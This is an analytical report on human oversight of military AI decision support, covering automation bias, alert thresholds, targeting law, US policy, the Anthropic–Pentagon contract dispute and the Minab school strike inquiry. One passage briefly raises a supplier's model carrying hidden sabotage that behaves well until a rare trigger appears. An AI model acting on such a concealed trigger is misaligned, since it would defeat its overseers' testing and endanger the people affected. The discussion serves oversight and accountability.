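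Faas and colleagues also list four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. Fatigue undermines her control, and monotony can reduce her motivation. The staff could cap the number of reviews in a shift and mark anything beyond the cap "not reviewed" before sending it out. A commander can allow for a missing review if he knows about it, but a hurried signature would mislead him into thinking the work had been properly checked.

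### Training and the right to object

In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft in the Iraq war, killing three people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita partly blame guidance that made automatic engagement the default and training that relied on rote drills. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the system was only semi-automatic, and a person approved firing on a misidentified target. According to Breaking Defense, the second shootdown came after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put humans firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is effectively fully automated.

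The Patriot case is strong evidence that a confirmation step can't replace competence. The evidence that training fixes the problem is weaker, because the West Point comparison did not isolate the effect of training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, and possibly requalification. Requalification would make sense whenever a revision changes where a model fails, because an analyst who knows the weak points of one version may look in the wrong places in the next. Training should also include cases in which the model is right and the analyst's first instinct is wrong, because the cadets did better only at resisting bad advice, while the Vincennes crew needed to accept good data.

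On the Vincennes, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else challenged the F-14 identification. Allowing people to object does little good if no one has to answer them. On the border staff, an objection could go to a named officer, who would have to record a reply before the assessment is sent or, in an emergency, send the objection with it.

The analyst also needs protection when her objection is wrong. If only objectors have to explain themselves, approving the model's assessment is always safer for her career. The software can create the same pressure if rejecting an assessment requires a page of text but approving it takes one click. None of the experiments described here tested such protections, so the case for them rests on past accidents and common sense. A staff can at least track how often its reviewers overrule the model. If nobody has done so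 for six months, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped challenging it. Deliberately planted errors will help show which is true.

### Whether speed leaves more time to think

Supporters of faster software argue, with good reason, that analysts could have hours to question hypotheses and sources if software takes over the data gathering that used to fill nearly all their time. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs made a similar point about Aegis in 1988. Its long-range radar gives operators extra time to gather data and make considered judgements, though much of that advantage disappears when a ship is close to an airfield, as the Vincennes was.

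Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* replies that systems which reduce mental load also encourage people to hand over judgement they should keep. An organisation may also use the saved time for something else. Suppose the border staff spends nine hours of a ten-hour day collecting data and one hour judging four assessments, or 15 minutes for each. New software cuts the collecting to one hour. The staff could now spend over two hours on each assessment. But if headquarters then asks for 54 assessments a day, each one gets 10 minutes, less than before.

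Recent experience suggests that militaries use at least some of the saved time to do more work. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that in the war with Iran, Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. They give no figures for how long anyone spent checking each target. A staff that claims its software has freed time for judgement should be able to show how many minutes its analysts spent on each assessment before and after the software arrived.

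## Deciding who may rely on an assessment, and for what

After testing and review, the border staff may all agree that 29% is the right figure for attack preparation and still not know what to do. The figure might justify sending a drone to look, but it is far from enough to justify firing a missile. Somebody has to decide which actions an assessment can support, and that is a separate job from building or checking the model.

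### When a probability justifies an alert

Suppose an alert puts the reserve brigade on shorter notice. A false alarm costs fuel, cancelled leave and some of the staff's credibility. The commander judges a missed attack to be nine times as bad. If p is the probability of an attack, staying quiet has an expected cost of 9 × p, and raising the alert has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.10, so the staff should raise the alert whenever the probability is above that. In general:

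threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

After the five recent exercises, the staff's figure for the hospital image depended on how much weight the staff gave its old cases. The table shows how each choice of weight affects the alert, with losses measured in units of one false alarm.

| How the staff treated its old cases | Attack preparation after the image | Expected cost of staying quiet | Expected cost of an alert | Alert? |
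|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the old figure | 0.29 | 2.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Counted it as 10 cases and added the new ones | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Halved those 10 cases first | 0.086 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No |

The last two rows differ only in whether somebody halved some old counts, but whether a brigade moves depends on that choice. The person who approves it is therefore making policy. They may not realize this, because a competent analyst could defend either choice and the change would look routine in a change log.

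The alert also depends on other judgements. At a probability of 8.6%, it would be justified if a missed attack were 11 times as bad as a false alarm instead of nine. It would also be justified if the staff raised the likelihood of seeing hospitals when an attack is being prepared to 0.90, which would bring the probability back up to 12%.

A commander who wants a warning in such a case should openly lower the threshold, not ask the staff to find a reason for a higher probability. Raising the probability would produce the same alert, but it would also distort every other decision that uses the number. To keep the threshold and the probability separate, the staff can record the cost ratio in a separate document, signed by the commander, and list in each proposed revision every stored case that would cross a threshold.

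The formula assumes that the alert prevents all the damage of a surprise attack. If a brigade on short notice could prevent only half of it, the ratio falls to 4.5 to 1 and the threshold rises to 0.18, so a probability of 0.11 no longer justifies an alert. The formula also assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, which nobody can confirm from two past attacks. Finally, it assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful, but a commander who has had six may ignore the seventh alert.

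### One assessment, several decisions

The same 29% can be more than enough for one decision and far too little for another. The cost ratios below are invented.

| Decision | Cost of a missed attack compared with acting needlessly | Threshold | Is 29% enough? | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to look | 49 to 1 | 2% | Yes | The duty officer |
| Put the reserve brigade on shorter notice | 9 to 1 | 10% | Yes | The force commander |
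| Call up reservists nationwide | 1 to 1 | 50% | No | The government |

Calling up reservists needlessly is so harmful partly because the army across the border may mistake it for preparation for an attack and call up its own reservists.

A staff should therefore pass on the probability as well as the alert. A ministry that hears "the warning model has triggered" may not realise that the model triggers at a probability of 10%. The developers of a warning model deliberately accept many false alarms. An officer who uses the output for another purpose accepts them too, without having chosen to, so permission to use a model should name the purpose as well as the version.

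### Why costs cannot settle a use of force

Suppose a model gives a 15% chance that a farmhouse near the border is an enemy command post. A commander who thinks missing a command post is nine times as bad as destroying a farmhouse would again have a threshold of 10%, so under the formula he would strike a building that is 85% likely to be somebody's home. The law of armed conflict prohibits that strike, whatever ratio he chooses.

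The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under Article 50, they must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether that person is one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

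A target's possible value can't make up for doubt about whether it is a military target. Commanders weigh harm to civilians against military advantage under the separate rule of proportionality, which covers the incidental harm from attacking a military target.

The duty to verify also applies when the probability is high. If the model gives 95%, a drone could look again within ten minutes, and the strike isn't urgent, the commander should send the drone. The duty covers checks that are "feasible", which Britain understands to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones. Better software can therefore make the duty more demanding. It is hard to argue that there was no time to check a database entry if an analyst could see with one click when somebody last confirmed it. This bears on the case of the school at Minab.

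Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. A staff that withdraws a faulty model version therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to tell everyone who may be acting on its output.

The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumptions. When Britain ratified the treaty, it said that the presumption for persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect one's own troops. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that US law contained such a presumption, but a 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. No percentage is therefore lawful or unlawful in itself. But an officer who sets a system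 to mark everyone above 60% has decided how much doubt to accept, and needs a justification other than the value of the targets.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Britain, Poland, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to verify targets part of customary law, which binds every state. The United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions but disputes some of the details.

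Even if the border staff knew that the army was preparing to attack, it would still have to establish what each building was before it could identify a lawful target. Whether the staff's country may strike first is a separate question, which depends on the UN Charter's rules on self-defence.

### Whether weapons review reaches the software

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own directives.

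Lawyers disagree about whether weapons reviews should cover decision-support software. On a narrow reading, software that only informs people is like a map or binoculars, which nobody reviews as weapons. On a broader reading, which the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska defended in a 2022 article, some decision-support systems shape attacks so much that they should be reviewed. The broader reading seems right for software that nominates targets, because its errors help determine who is attacked. It is much less convincing for a model that estimates whether a build-up is an exercise.

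Frequent revisions make legal review harder. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews says that a state should review a weapon again when it modifies it. If that applies to targeting software, a retrained classifier could need a new review. Project Maven's first team produced six versions of its software in about eight days, and lawyers could hardly have reviewed each one from scratch. They could instead approve limits in advance, such as the kinds of object the software may label and maximum error rates, and review a new version only if it exceeds them.

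A change of purpose may escape review altogether. If an officer starts using the border staff's warning model to help choose targets, no developer has changed the code and no new version appears in any log, but the new use changes the legal position more than repeated retraining would.

### What the other rules cover

Most official rules either are fairly strict but apply only to weapons, or apply to all military AI but are general or non-binding.

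| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover a stand-alone assessment model? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Articles 50, 52 and 57 | States that are parties, with overlapping customary duties for others | Yes, once somebody uses the output to plan or decide on an attack |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | States that are parties | Disputed |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The US military | Only if the software is part of a weapon system |
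| Britain's directive on dependable AI | British defence organisations | Yes |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | The allies, as a political commitment | Yes |
| Political Declaration on military AI | The states that endorse it, as a political commitment | Yes |

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A weapon must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including functions that find and prioritise targets for an operator. An assessment program that runs on a separate computer can do much the same work without being part of any weapon. The 2023 version was still the reference point in July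 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) noted that the phrase about human judgment still lacked a clear definition.

The British directive is broader, covering AI across defence, including the back office. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation, so an overseer knows whom to ask. NATO's six principles, from 2021, include traceability and "governability", meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles don't specify who on a staff must approve a revised likelihood.

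The Political Declaration, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, explicitly mentions decision support. Under it, states should give each system well-defined uses, train people to recognise automation bias, and monitor self-learning systems so that their safety features do not degrade. These measures are close to what the border staff needs, but the declaration has no inspectors or penalties.

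Government experts have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2017, most recently with a mandate to prepare elements of an instrument for a 2026 review conference. That mandate does not cover most decision support. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 has a wider scope and affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, but it adds no new duties. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI are similarly broad but have been losing support among the major powers. China did not endorse the 2024 summit's document. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 states endorsed the result, and the United States and China did not.

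### Whether the existing law is enough

The Pentagon holds that people make the decisions and that existing law already binds them. Its strategy documents present AI as support for personnel and leave decisions to military leaders and authorised staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Many military lawyers reason similarly. The Law of War Manual says that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not weapons, so a commander who uses software has the same duties as one who uses a paper map. Lawyers judge such a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, and a tool that finds a school he would have missed makes it easier to comply with the law.

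The Red Cross agrees that the law addresses people, but draws a more cautious conclusion. It argues that whoever has to make the legal judgement needs the time and understanding to do so, and that software that speeds up the process can take both away. For autonomous weapons, it also wants a treaty banning unpredictable systems and those that target people.

Campaigners doubt that existing law will restrain armies in practice, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition also wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations and risked violations of the laws of war. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, the Center for American Progress asks Congress to put strong safeguards in the annual defense bill.

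The military lawyers have the better argument about the moment of attack, where the duties in Article 57 apply whatever tool is used. Their argument is weaker for the earlier steps. The officer who halved the old counts at the border neither planned nor decided on an attack, and hardly any rule of international law covers whom he should ask. For those steps, an overseer has to rely on national procedures and on enough people being available to carry them out.

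### Rules and staff in Washington

In the United States those people are scarce. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had only three of its ten posts filled in February, and it is behind on its work. According to a Government Accountability Office report of 14 October that Oliverio describes, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A working council meant to coordinate them didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other work had got in the way, including guidance on generative AI. The auditors recommended addressing the division's staffing needs and giving the council a formal charter.

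These numbers measure activity, and an unfinished task doesn't necessarily mean a model is unsafe. The armed services also have their own lawyers and testers. But the 2022 plan was the Pentagon's own list of what responsible use required, so its officials can't easily dismiss the 29 unfinished tasks as outsiders' demands.

The shortage is also hard to measure. In an earlier report, GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and in 2024 planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026. As of September 2025, it had not given GAO a further update.

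The Pentagon's purchasing rules have gaps at the points where revising a model could change policy. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took two imaginary programmes, one AI and one conventional, through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. They checked whether the guidance gave explicit support, partial support or none for each document and decision. The guidance covered modular development and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain, and dealing with drift.

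Additional guidance fills some of these gaps, but it is scattered. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that a programme office may need, and they conclude that offices fall back on their own, inconsistent interpretations. They recommend adding a branch for AI to the pathway instead of creating a separate process. They examined the rules as written, and an experienced office may do better than its instructions. Their list omits the Pentagon's manual on testing AI, which tells programmes to define in advance what will trigger new tests, so a programme manager who worked from the same 20 documents could miss it too.

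Congress may write some of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that people be able to supervise autonomous and AI systems, intervene, and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting.

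The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. Most of the duties it lists fit systems that help to select or attack targets, so it is unclear how much they would affect a model that only estimates what an army intends. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against adaptive opponents, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

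The full House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, the latest texts were still that version and the Senate committee's. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two on Asian policy. The rules on human judgment could therefore change or disappear before the bill becomes law.

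Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The experiments and accidents in the previous section support their view. A reviewer who catches one error in ten would satisfy a law that requires only "human approval".

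### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether the company that makes a model may limit what an army does with it, and none of these rules covers that. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause leaves the law and the department's own policy as the only limits on how it uses them.

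Anthropic already had a separate usage policy for the Pentagon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, so work like the border staff's was never in dispute. In negotiations that began in autumn 2025, the company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but it kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

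Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions.

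The best argument for the Pentagon is about accountability. Voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander needs to know before an operation what his software may be used for. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over its lawful military uses.

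The court found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its model were purely contractual. The company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. That undercuts the fear that a supplier could switch off the software during an operation. A Pentagon official raised this fear in a declaration on 17 March and left it out of his next one a week later. Because Anthropic could not enforce the limits, they protected people only if the Pentagon chose to honour them.

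The Pentagon's remaining worry was that Anthropic might one day deliver a subverted update. An assessment staff needs to test any supplier's update the same way it tests its own model revisions. These tests might miss sabotage, since a model could behave well until a rare trigger appears, but that risk exists with every supplier of a model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

Two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's response, reaching different results under different laws. Hegseth used both laws. According to the legal publication Lawfare, one, known as section 3252, allows a company to be excluded from defense contracts, and the other, which includes section 4713, can apply to all federal contracts.

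In March, Lawfare reports, Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's measures. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had failed to meet the requirements of section 3252. The official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the contract, although the department's regulations assign the assessment to its under secretary for intelligence. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

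In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in the case about section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had also pointed to the model's unpredictability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability alone can't single out Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The real difference between the two rulings is therefore trust in the company.

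Both rulings can stand, as the Pentagon argued before the second one when it told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may bar it from defense work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably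 agree. Morse bases this on the full court's record, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, and the limits call for different answers. A limit set because a model is not reliable enough for a task rests on a technical finding. Whoever has the final say, an "any lawful use" clause doesn't make the model fit for every lawful use. A staff should want to hear such a finding from any supplier, check it by testing, and drop the limit once a later version passes.

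The limit on mass surveillance would matter even if the model worked perfectly, because it concerns what a government should be allowed to do to its own citizens. A contract is a poor place to set such a limit, since the next supplier may sign without it. Congress could set one for all suppliers, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee's text is less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival proposals from Democratic senators.

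## Reconstructing an error and establishing who answers for it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The mission's figure is probably the better one to use because the mission isn't a party to the war.

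Journalists have since described several failures, beginning with an out-of-date database entry. An inquiry has to establish what happened in each before anyone can fairly say who should answer for the deaths.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images and videos also show that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that it had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, where officers used the data to create the strike coordinates. The New York Times (2026) reported this on 11 March, citing people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary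 findings. On the same day, Reuters (2026) cited two sources who said that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike.

A check against recent imagery should have caught the error. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. But the age of the images may not fully explain the error. According to later reporting, the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. If so, even the old images showed that the site had changed.

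One analyst did notice the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times reported this in an article on what investigators found, which The Decoder summarises in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

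Staff reviewed the building several times after that without correcting the entry. Repeated reviews add little when every reviewer looks up the same wrong entry. The analyst's note was the only check known to have used different evidence. Like the border staff's objections, it needed a named officer who had to reply. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defense secretary in a letter whether the Pentagon has any formal procedure for reporting such concerns.

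Commanders did receive a more general warning. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources in CNN reporter Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gave the reason as "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Many outlets repeated the story, but their articles are not new evidence because it still rests on the same three anonymous people.

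The safeguard here would have been to require anyone dismissing such an alert to sign a reason for that particular target. Whether it would have worked depends partly on how many targets had alerts, which is not public. If nearly all did, officers may have clicked through the alerts as the radiation-therapy operators did. They could still have started by checking buildings that had their own entrance to the street. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

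The last three steps in the sequence come from Bloomberg's September account, which cited people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of that account, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and the Maven Smart System included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

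If Maven had shown the age of the entry beside its recommendation, a reviewer would have had a reason to look again. It may have done so, but nobody has published what the screen showed. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much is also hard to assess, because after any disaster people seem to have trusted their tools too much. It would help to know how many of Maven's recommendations the same staff rejected that day, and how many minutes they spent on each one. The pace was high, as US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of over 340 a day, by a White House count that Klare cites.

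The civilian-harm specialists were a safeguard. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role, and The Public's Radio, carrying an NPR report, said these teams had been cut by 90%. They might well have found the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A rule requiring their signature on every target list would have made their absence obvious before the strike.

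### Whether people or AI were to blame

In March, two accounts blamed people more than AI. Officials told the New York Times that the error was unlikely to have resulted from new technology and probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that people had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and judged that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

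| Account | Basis | What went wrong | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, March | People briefed on preliminary findings | Nobody verified outdated DIA data | Officials thought it an unlikely cause |
| Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign | Analysts missed the changes or failed to record them | None in the error, and AI might have prevented it |
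| Bloomberg, September | People involved in the internal review | An old label, too much trust in Maven and no civilian-harm check | Maven recommended the site to people who then decided |
| UN fact-finding mission | Its own investigation | The US made a civilian object the object of an attack | No finding reported |
| Pentagon | Official statements | Still under investigation | No published finding |

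The March and September accounts are mostly compatible because they concern different steps. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, years before anyone used Maven to plan this war. Maven then reportedly passed the entry on as a recommendation. Albergotti is right that software could have found the school by comparing old and new images or searching the web. But software that doesn't check the database will repeat its errors, and faster than a person could. Both kinds of software are called AI, which is one reason the argument over blame has been confused.

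Where the accounts conflict, Bloomberg's sources seem better informed than Albergotti's, because they took part in the review and spoke after months of investigation. But they are anonymous too, and people inside an inquiry may have their own reasons to shift blame between officers, agencies and a supplier.

The missiles might have hit the school even without Maven, a possibility an investigator would want to examine. Albergotti's sources thought the compound was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and officers working from paper could have chosen it too. In 1999, long before Maven, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

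Maven could still have made a difference by moving the site up the list or by leaving less time to check it. The timing mattered because the missiles struck on a school morning, and the same mistake at night would probably have destroyed an empty building. To establish whether Maven made a difference, someone would have to rebuild the first day's target list with and without its ranking.

### What has happened to the inquiry

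In March, the Pentagon opened a formal fact-finding inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, led by a general from outside the chain of command of those involved, according to Lawfare. An unnamed official said the inquiry would determine how the mistake happened, not whether it did.

The military also normally assesses the effects of a notable strike in three phases. Within a week of this strike, analysts had finished the first two, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources say that nobody ordered this phase, which they call unprecedented for such a strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it, because the case needed people with no connection to the agencies that might have played a part in the strike.

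The official has a point, because the DIA supplied the wrong label and would have been reviewing its own work. But the independent general submitted a report in April to Central Command, which had approved the strikes, and Central Command was still holding it in July. Central Command had also restricted access to the interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have learned from them. The official explained the delay by saying the failures went back years and needed more examination.

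President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In July he said old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have caused it, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Members of Congress demanded the report several times. In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, a plan also covered in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since the elections on 3 November.

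Earlier inquiries moved faster. The Pentagon released its report on the USS Vincennes within two months of the shootdown. After a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed at least 42 people, the military published a redacted report in under seven months. Both reports also dealt with classified systems and procedures, so secrecy alone is a weak explanation for a delay of more than nine months.

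### What an audit record has to hold

Even a willing investigator can reach the wrong answer if the model has changed since the error. Suppose the army across the border does attack. When the hospital image arrived, the border staff had just halved its old counts, so the model put the probability of attack preparation at 8.6%. That was below the 10% threshold, and nobody raised an alert. After the attack, the staff raises the model's likelihood of forward hospitals, given attack preparation, from 0.60 to 0.90.

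The duty officer followed the rules, and the decision that mattered was the approval of the halved counts. But when the investigator now runs the same image through the current model, the result is 12%, which makes it look as if she ignored a figure above the threshold. Without the old version of the model, an inquiry would wrongly blame her.

An audit record stores the data, model version, output and human actions so that somebody can reconstruct an assessment. In this case it would need the following.

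| What to keep | In the border case | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their dates | The hospital image, when the camera took it, when it arrived and where it came from | Whether the staff used old or repeated evidence |
| Version | The tables with the halved counts, and who approved them | Whether a revision changed the result |
| Full output | Exercise 90%, attack preparation 8.6%, rotation 1% | How close the figure was to the threshold |
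| What the user saw | "No alert", with the probabilities one click away | Whether the duty officer could have known how close it was |
| Time spent | Four minutes, without opening the image | Whether the review could have found a problem |
| Objections | An analyst's own estimate of 20%, with no reply | Whether somebody gave a warning, and who received it |
| Approval | The duty officer's, for early warning only | Who decided, and whether anyone used the assessment for something else |

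If the DIA has since corrected its entry for Minab, an investigator who opens it today will see the building listed as a school. The record therefore has to store both the date each fact became true and the date the database first contained it. For Minab, the first is the date the building became a school, and the second is no earlier than 28 February 2026. The analyst's note from 2019 falls between them, which shows that part of the delay arose inside the intelligence system, after somebody had seen the change.

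The row on what the user saw may determine how blame for the Minab strike is divided. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that planners can choose which datasets such platforms use, and that the platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. It argues that, if the system did run on outdated data, this was a preventable configuration failure. CNN's sources say commanders bypassed alerts. Stored screens would quickly show whether those alerts were visible when an officer approved the strike. If they were, that officer has much more to explain. If they disappeared when the target moved from the development platform into Maven's list, the fault lies largely with whoever connected the two.

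Because a language model's answers vary, the staff has to store the answers it receives, along with the documents the model retrieved. The staff may also lose access to the model. Claude was part of Maven at the time of the strike. It did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Pentagon has since been removing it. Unless someone kept the outputs or a working copy, an investigator can no longer test whether a summary by Claude left out something about Minab.

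Anyone who might be blamed has a motive to edit the record. A common protection is to give each entry a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing one entry then changes every later code, and an office outside the command that holds a recent code can detect the change. This doesn't stop anyone from writing a false entry. A log of how long an analyst had a screen open also can't show that she was paying attention, since she may have left her desk.

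The record-keeping rule in the Senate committee's draft defense bill would cover the first rows of the table well but would barely cover the rows about people, even though most of the disputed questions about Minab concern what people saw and did. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

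### Who can be held responsible

States are the easiest to hold responsible in law, if not in practice. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. This rule appears in the Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, and in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The rule applies whether an officer, a database or a program introduced the error, because software that an army uses has no separate legal standing. A state that breaks the law of war must make reparation.

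The claimant still has to show a breach. The duty to verify a target requires only what is feasible, so an army that made every feasible check and was still wrong may not have violated it. The reported alerts therefore matter a great deal. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in March that the strike violated the laws of war and was no "blameless mistake", because the military clearly hadn't taken all feasible precautions. The preliminary findings then supported this judgement only in part, since they had not established why nobody had checked the data. If CNN's account is right, commanders knew that the data needed checking and chose not to wait, which makes the judgement much harder to dispute.

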